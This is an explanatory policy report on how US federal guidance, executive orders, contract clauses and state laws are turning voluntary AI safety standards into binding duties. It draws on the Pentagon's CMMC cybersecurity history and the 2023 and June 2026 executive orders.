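# Likely future US regulation of AI safety: agency guidance, contract terms and a possible federal safeguards law

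## How voluntary guidance becomes binding on AI companies

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, though several proposals are before Congress. The handful of companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead face executive orders, technical advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the Commerce Department body that writes voluntary standards), a safety accord between the White House and six companies, terms in government contracts, and the laws of a few states.

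Most of the federal material is voluntary guidance, which is advice from a federal body that no company is legally required to follow. A binding rule is a duty that a court, regulator or contracting party can enforce, whether it comes from a statute, a regulation or a contract. The wording alone often doesn't show whether a provision is binding. For example, "Test a model for hacking ability before releasing it" is only advice when NIST publishes it, but a developer that signs a purchase contract containing the same words is obliged to follow them.

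### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer written for Congress, notes that no statute gives the President a general power to issue one. An order has legal effect only when it draws on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. The President heads the executive branch, so he can tell the Commerce Department to design a test for AI models. But to require a private company to take the test, he needs a statute that already gives him or the agency authority over what the company does. Such statutes exist for some subjects, including exports, but none covers frontier safety in general.

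Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws, shows the limits of what an executive order can do. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* says the order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state law, and Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) adds that it is not self-executing. The order gave federal agencies tasks to complete by March 11, 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met that deadline, by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the meantime, companies still had to obey the state laws that covered them.

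Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced models, is carefully written to avoid creating duties. It invites developers to give the government early access to their models, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points to a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A later President can also generally revoke an executive order without asking Congress, as Richards explains. President Joe Biden signed a long order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report leaves open whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

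### Guidance and regulations

Once an agency has its instructions, it can respond with guidance or a regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains the difference. A regulation, which lawyers call a "legislative rule", needs authority delegated by Congress. The agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments. It then publishes the final text at least 30 days before the regulation takes effect, and companies can challenge it in court straight away. Once in effect, the regulation has the force of law.

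Guidance skips nearly all of this. An agency uses it to tell the public how it interprets a statute or plans to use its discretion. The agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly, but guidance generally isn't binding. NIST's AI documents have even less force, because NIST does not police AI companies and cannot penalize a developer that ignores its advice.

Even when a guidance document is labeled nonbinding, courts look at what it does in practice. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two Environmental Protection Agency documents that reached the federal appeals court in Washington. One told agency staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The court declined to review it because companies did not have to do anything, state permitting authorities could ignore it, and the agency could not base an enforcement action on it. The court agreed to review the other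 document, which was also labeled nonbinding but required state authorities to fix weak air-monitoring rules by adding new terms to companies' permits.

If officials began to punish companies for staying out of a "voluntary" AI scheme, a developer could try the same argument, that the scheme was in effect a regulation made without public comment. The argument might fail, because federal law exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from the comment requirement, and the government would surely invoke national security.

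Observers disagree about how often guidance is coercive in this way. Some critics accuse agencies of treating their own advice as law to avoid public comment and congressional attention. Others think agencies mostly act in good faith but that regulated companies still feel pressure to comply. A third group has gathered empirical evidence that agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny.

### Five routes from advice to duty

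Congress can enact guidance as it stands, or order an agency to turn it into regulations. It did roughly the second in 2015, when it told the federal truck-safety agency to incorporate its guidance into regulations where practicable. The nearest example in AI is a proposal. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a discussion draft, released by two House members in June 2026, that would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit within NIST that tests advanced models. Statutes are slow to pass and hard to repeal, so companies and safety advocates both care a lot about their wording.

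An agency can make a rule without waiting for Congress if an existing statute already covers the conduct. The Biden administration used export-control law this way. Its AI Diffusion Rule added model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the list of controlled exports, but Trump later rescinded it (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Agencies can also use existing powers to act faster than they could by writing a rule. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government did not publish its legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, thought the most likely source was the export-control statute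 of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) seems to overstate the case in concluding that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disavowed. A licensing regime has standards that the next applicant can read, and Rozenshtein complained that the letter had none. But the episode does show that a developer subject to no general safety rule can still receive an order it must obey within hours.

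As a customer, the government can make standards a condition of its contracts without a new statute or power over the whole industry. The General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, did this in October 2026 with a contract clause for language models. A supplier that accepts such a clause must comply with it, even if the underlying standard was originally voluntary. Developers that sell nothing to the government are not bound unless they supply a contractor who has to pass the terms on. Purchasing standards can still set expectations in the wider market, and Ropes & Gray cite California's certification scheme for AI vendors to the state as an example.

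Courts and regulators can give guidance force after the fact by using it to judge whether a company behaved honestly or carefully. They can judge a company's honesty against a standard it has publicly said it follows. The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Suppose a signatory told its customers that independent auditors check its models, but hired none. Nobody could sue it for breaching the accord, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue it over the false statement.

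In a negligence suit, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done, and a standard that most of the industry follows is useful evidence of the answer. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the June 2026 order to have this effect because, it says, voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care. No court has yet ruled that way on the order, but the forecast is plausible. It gives companies an awkward choice, because joining a scheme helps to establish the standard and staying out leaves them open to comparison with those who joined. The White House may act before the courts do, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

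Finally, a state legislature can write the guidance into state law. California, New York and Illinois have done so for frontier developers, with legislation on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits serious risks from its models. Leading developers were already publishing these voluntarily, so the states were making an existing industry practice compulsory. States can do this without federal permission, unless the federal government forbids it.

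### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes two main forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers from the federal law's structure and purpose that it displaces state law.

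A court may draw that inference because federal regulation fills a whole field, in which case even state laws that agree with the federal scheme are preempted. It may also draw it because state and federal law conflict. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8%, growers could not lawfully sell any avocados there, and the state law would be preempted. A subtler conflict arises when it is possible to obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

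Whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling depends on this last point. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling is also a maximum, so stricter state laws are unenforceable. The Supreme Court reached different results in two similar car-safety cases. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued under state law that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among several restraints, and the Court found that this variety was a deliberate federal aim, so the state claim failed. In *Williamson v. Mazda*, federal rules let carmakers choose between two kinds of seatbelt, but the Court allowed the state claim because preserving that choice was not a significant federal objective.

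An AI statute would face the same uncertainty. Adkins and colleagues warn that even when a statute has a preemption clause, a court can still find implied preemption beyond the clause's terms. If Congress wanted to set a federal minimum that states could exceed, it would do well to include a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law. To stop states from setting stricter rules, Congress would have to decide whether to bar negligence suits in state courts as well. Barring them would weaken one of the other ways guidance gains force.

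The federal proposals of 2026 disagree on whether to displace state laws. The June draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), could displace the three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, is described by Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act existed only as an outline when it was announced in November.

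Supporters of preemption generally argue that a company with one national product should answer to one set of rules, written by people with the relevant expertise. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, and they see state lawsuits as a way to catch harms that federal regulators miss. The opponents' argument is stronger for AI as long as there is no federal standard to replace the state ones. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

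### Timeline, October 2023 to January 2027

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI | None now; revoked |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden order | In effect |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Directs federal agencies; cancels no state law by itself |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers |
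| September 29, 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nonbinding |
| October 2026 | The General Services Administration issues its contract clause for language models | Binds suppliers whose contracts contain it |
| November 2026 | House members publish the SAFE AI Act outline; the FRONTIER Act undergoes revision | None unless enacted |
| January 2027 | A new Congress convenes | Bills not enacted by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them |

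## Two earlier cases: defence cybersecurity and the 2023 AI order

In defence cybersecurity, the Pentagon made a voluntary NIST publication a contract requirement within about two months, then spent more than ten years trying to check whether contractors were complying. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, started with a compulsory duty to report large training runs. That duty ended less than fifteen months later, but most of the voluntary technical work around it continued.

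### From NIST advice to a contract term

NIST published Special Publication 800-171 in June 2015. It lists security measures for organisations outside government that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning government information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings for a weapon part. The second revision, which defence contractors still use, has 110 requirements. Most are concrete, such as limiting who can log in, asking for a second proof of identity besides a password, and keeping records of what users do on the system. The publication did not by itself legally oblige contractors to meet these requirements.

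The Pentagon changed that in August 2015 by rewriting clause 252.204-7012 of its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause dated from 2013 and had used a different selection of NIST controls. The new version required contractors that held sensitive defence information to implement 800-171 and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It also contained a flow-down, a term requiring contractors to pass their duties on to subcontractors. Contractors objected that they could not comply immediately, and the Pentagon gave them until December 31, 2017.

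The clause applies whichever version of 800-171 is current when the Pentagon invites bids, so NIST could in principle change contractors' duties by publishing a new edition. In May 2024, when NIST was about to release a third revision, the Pentagon prevented this by issuing a class deviation, an authorised departure from the standard purchasing regulations, that held contractors to the second revision.

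### Why contractors' own word was not enough

For the first few years, a contractor mostly vouched for its own security by signing the contract. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in July 2019 that the contractors it audited did not consistently apply the required measures, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. A year earlier, the Washington Post had reported that Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network.

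The Pentagon's first remedy was to make self-assessment more precise. From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves and post the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses between one and five for most missing measures, so its score can fall as low as minus 203. But companies still assessed themselves. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was minus 142, but the company left the old score in place until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

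The MORSECORP facts are public because of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million in March 2025. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne had paid $9 million in July 2022 after a former cybersecurity manager accused it of misrepresenting its compliance. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing Group, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations about an internal system that Raytheon used on 29 defence contracts.

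These cases show how a NIST document that carries no penalties can still cost a company millions of dollars. NIST wrote the standard, the DFARS clause required contractors to meet it, and the False Claims Act penalised false statements about compliance. Enforcement under the Act is slow, though, and often depends on an insider coming forward. The government must also prove that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if an agency regularly pays despite knowing that a requirement has been broken, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A contractor could therefore point to the Pentagon's own audits and argue that officials knew about the gaps and kept paying.

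### Certification, and the suspension of its second phase

The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 so that someone other than the contractor would check compliance before a contract was awarded. Contractors found the first version, which had five levels, too complicated. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Pentagon later simplified it.

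CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes the three levels of the current version. Level 1 requires basic precautions from companies that hold only routine contract information. Level 2 requires companies with CUI to meet 800-171. Level 3 adds further measures and a government-led assessment for high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers. A company needs a score of at least 80% for Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). It must affirm its compliance every year, and if it passes with gaps, it has 180 days to close them.

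The department finished the rule that defines the programme in October 2024 and the matching contract rule on September 10, 2025. Phase 1, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. Phase 2 was due on November 10, 2026. It would have required companies handling CUI to obtain third-party assessments at Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*.

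On July 13, 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced the immediate suspension of Phase 2, which had not yet begun, in the press release *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove third-party and government certification requirements from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. Phase 1 and clause 7012 remain in force, and the department says it will enforce 800-171 through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

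| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | |
| August 2015 | The Pentagon writes it into clause 7012 | 2 months |
| December 2017 | Deadline for contractors to comply | 2 years 4 months |
| January 2020 | The Pentagon releases the first version of CMMC | 2 years 1 month |
| November 2020 | Contractors must start posting self-assessment scores | 10 months |
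| October 2024 | CMMC programme rule | 3 years 11 months |
| November 2025 | Phase 1 begins | 1 year 1 month |
| July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends Phase 2 | 8 months |

The official reason was the cost of third-party certification, which the department said was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also thinks CMMC puts too much weight on how a company looks on the day of the assessment. She said more than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That isn't surprising, because the department was asking the companies that pay for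 certification.

On the other side, Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create the programme, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, defends private-sector assessment but supports cutting duplicated paperwork. Two industry surveys reported in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) point to the same weakness as the MORSECORP case, with contractors growing more confident in their compliance than their evidence justified. All of these sources have some stake in certification, and the surveys came from companies that sell compliance products, but the inspector general, who had no commercial interest, found much the same problem in 2019.

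The cost argument is also incomplete. The suspension spares a small company the assessor's bill, but the company must still meet all the requirements of 800-171 and risks liability under the False Claims Act if it overstates its score. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the halt came partly because businesses were struggling to meet the existing standards. If so, the suspension doesn't make the standards easier to meet, and it makes failures less visible.

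Many contractors have continued despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC services, either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. The Pentagon's reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

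### Section 1513: the same system for AI

Congress has told the Pentagon to build AI security rules on this unsettled foundation. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act that became law in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to require contractors to follow the framework.

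The provision covers model weights, training data, source code, the methods used to develop an AI system, and the software used to test whether the system is trustworthy. It applies to any company with a Pentagon contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. The framework must deal with insider threats, theft, tampering and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. It prioritises the most capable systems, and its strictest tier of protection should be similar to that of the government's own national security systems. This could become one of the most demanding federal security duties for a frontier developer that sells to the Pentagon.

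But the section also requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the department to favour speed. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They want Congress to examine the cost-benefit analysis closely.

Congress also asked that the framework extend existing defence cybersecurity schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. This made sense in December 2025, a month after Phase 1 had begun. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) therefore advised AI contractors to prepare early, noting that CMMC had caught many companies unprepared despite taking years to arrive. After July 2026, the department would be extending a programme with no third-party checks in operation. It could still write AI requirements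 into an ordinary DFARS clause, as it did with 800-171, and rely on self-assessment.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for either the framework or the contract rule. The only firm date was June 16, 2026, when the department owed Congress a progress update. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, treated the framework as still to come and did not say whether the department had delivered the update. A related provision, section 1512, required a wider review of how the department secures its AI, with findings due by August 31, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion article. For now, section 1513 requires the Pentagon to produce rules but places no direct requirements on AI companies.

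### The 2023 order's reporting duty

Biden's Executive Order 14110 took a more direct approach to AI companies. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a powerful "dual-use" model, meaning one that could seriously threaten security. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was above public estimates for any model then on the market. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

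A company over the threshold had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training process from interference. It also had to report who held the model weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

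Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President steer industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from businesses, and wilful refusal is a crime. Commerce had long used this power to survey defence-related industries. Supporters saw reports on frontier models as a natural extension, since the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Critics in industry and Congress argued that a power to study the industrial base did not justify permanent monitoring of commercial software, and no court settled the question.

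Even on the supporters' reading, section 705 was a narrow basis for AI safety regulation. It let Commerce ask developers what tests they had run and what the results were, but gave Commerce no power to order further tests or block a release.

Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024, and on September 11 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. A company would notify the bureau each quarter if it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations within the next six months, or if it acquired a computing cluster above a set size. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Comments closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

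Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and repealed it on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. He did not change section 705, so a later President could try to impose the same reporting duty again.

### What outlasted the order

Some documents that people associate with the Biden order did not depend on it. Congress had asked NIST for an AI risk framework in a law passed at the start of 2021, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before the order. The framework has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using it decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out where a system could cause harm, tests for those harms, and acts on what it finds. NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use and set no pass mark.

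The generative AI profile is a better test of whether guidance survives when the order behind it is revoked, because the 2023 order called for it. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a companion to the framework. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions in response. NIST also produced guidance on labelling synthetic content in response to the order. The profile remained available after the revocation, but in its July 2025 AI Action Plan the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework.

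The government's testing unit also survived under a new name. Commerce created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in the weeks around the 2023 order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security and competitiveness.

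Testing with both companies continued. In September 2025 CAISI reported that its staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI has also continued to write guidance, including a January 2026 draft on how to run and report automated benchmark tests of language models.

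Companies have their own reasons to accept this kind of arrangement. OpenAI got expert security testing and the government learned about a frontier product, though no rule compelled either of them to take part. But a voluntary agreement does little about a developer that doesn't want to participate, and the review framework under the June 2026 order has the same weakness. The compulsory reports of 2023 would have covered such a developer, at least if it trained a large enough model.

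### How NIST's AI texts gain force without a federal mandate

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, refers to the generative AI profile. Among other things, the act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and the penalty for a violation that a company cannot cure is up to $200,000.

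Under the Texas law, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of the NIST profile or another recognised AI risk framework. It can also rely on discovering the violation in other ways, such as adversarial testing. This defence is narrower than a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST, which is how many people describe the law. A company that adopted the profile but did not notice a violation until the attorney general wrote to it would not qualify on that ground.

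The defence probably has modest practical value, because the main prohibitions require intent and a company with a serious compliance programme was never a likely target. I expect it to affect company lawyers more, because they now have a specific document to recommend.

Because the Texas law refers to the "latest version" of the profile, NIST can also change the terms of the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature. The Pentagon blocked this kind of automatic change in 2024 by tying its requirements to the second revision of 800-171. Texas is taking a smaller risk, since a revision could weaken or complicate a defence but could not create a new offence.

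Ohio tried the idea earlier in cybersecurity. Since 2018, it has offered businesses that follow a recognised security standard, such as 800-171, a defence against some data-breach lawsuits.

Private contracts can also make the AI Risk Management Framework binding. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can require the vendor to follow it, and the vendor then owes the hospital that duty regardless of federal policy. But the framework is harder to enforce than 800-171. An inspector can check whether a company uses multifactor authentication, whereas two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether it has "managed" a risk. A buyer that wants an enforceable promise would do better to specify the evidence it expects, such as a written risk assessment before launch and test results after each major update.

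NIST's texts can also serve as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence suit, even before most companies follow them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that would have brought weather warnings. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A plaintiff could similarly use the NIST profile to show that a precaution was known and practical. The developer could answer that the profile is a long list of suggestions from which companies are meant to choose. Following the profile would help the developer's case but would not guarantee a win.

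### How far two cases can support a prediction

Like contract terms, an executive order can stay in force after the President who issued it leaves office, if the next President likes the result. President Barack Obama ordered the NIST Cybersecurity Framework in 2013, NIST published it in 2014, and Congress gave NIST's work on it a statutory basis later that year. Trump left Obama's order standing, and in 2017 he required federal agencies to use the framework.

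Even if the Biden administration had finished the 2024 reporting rule, it might not have survived. The administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration abandoned it within months. The Pentagon halted the second phase of the CMMC rules with two memos, even though those rules were final. Repealing a final rule usually takes more work than dropping a proposal, but officials who dislike a rule can often stop applying it much sooner than they can repeal it.

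The two cases also differ in ways largely unrelated to legal form. Many defence contractors depend on the Pentagon for their income and will accept terms that a frontier developer with millions of other customers might refuse. NIST SP 800-171 dealt with a familiar problem and gave companies a list of requirements to work through, while the 2023 order called for information about a technology whose risks were still in dispute. The order also became a campaign issue in a way that cybersecurity never did. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

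The two cases do share a more limited pattern. The technical documents lasted, but the requirements for outside scrutiny, third-party certification in one case and compulsory reports in the other, ran into trouble. Companies have good reason to lobby against scrutiny because it costs them money and exposes their failures, whereas few people will campaign to withdraw a NIST publication. If section 1513 follows the same course, AI contractors will probably see security requirements in their contracts, backed by self-assessment and the False Claims Act, well before independent checks begin. A major theft of model weights could quickly change that sequence.

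## The June 2026 order on government review before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to the government before other outsiders can use them. Within a month, though, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had held back a third model at the White House's request. Critics on the left and the right now say the scheme amounts to licensing.

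### Mythos and the May draft

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Such a model can help a bank find and fix weak points in its network, but it can also help criminals break in. By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

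Trump postponed a signing planned for May. The signed order cut early access to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this a "minor win" for the tech industry in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but thought the rest was substantially the same as the drafts. The government would still decide which models the order covered and have a say in who got them early, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

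### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with frontier models. It assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

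Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a set of scored tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray noted that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of judging commercial products. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capability, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

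The second task was to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The order doesn't list these partners, but section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models to defend their systems.

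The 30-day period in the order runs up to the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe it as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on March 31 and release it to the public on April 30, the government could start its review on March 1, two months before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last.

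Section 3(c) prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing or preclearance requirement. It doesn't take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. However, as Just Security pointed out, the order cites no statute that could support a permit system. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if its review ran past 30 days.

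### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). According to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), officials went through the framework on August 4 with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The officials told the companies that the White House would not publish it.

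The order makes the benchmark classified, but not the framework. When Axios raised this, the official gave no security reason and replied that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders therefore rely mostly on anonymous people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Because of the exemption, the framework does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

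During a review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework covers companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals overlooked. Officials from several offices share the work of reviewing, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Officials learn more about the product the public will get when they test it late, but the developer then has less time to fix any problems they find.

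Public information about federal testing may have shrunk in another way. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Several groups have tried to get the framework released. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. A week later, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did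 not know, among other things, which models it covers or who can read it.

### Which models the government has reviewed

The documented cases all date from June and July, before officials had finished the framework.

| Developer and model | Government involvement | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Testing before the June 9 launch; export controls from June 12 to June 30 | Fable 5 offline until July 1 and relaunched with a stricter filter; Mythos 5 back from June 26 for approved US organisations only |
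| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | White House request for a limited launch | Approved partners only from June 26; general release on July 9 |
| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Access before release, which Google disclosed on July 21 | No known delay |

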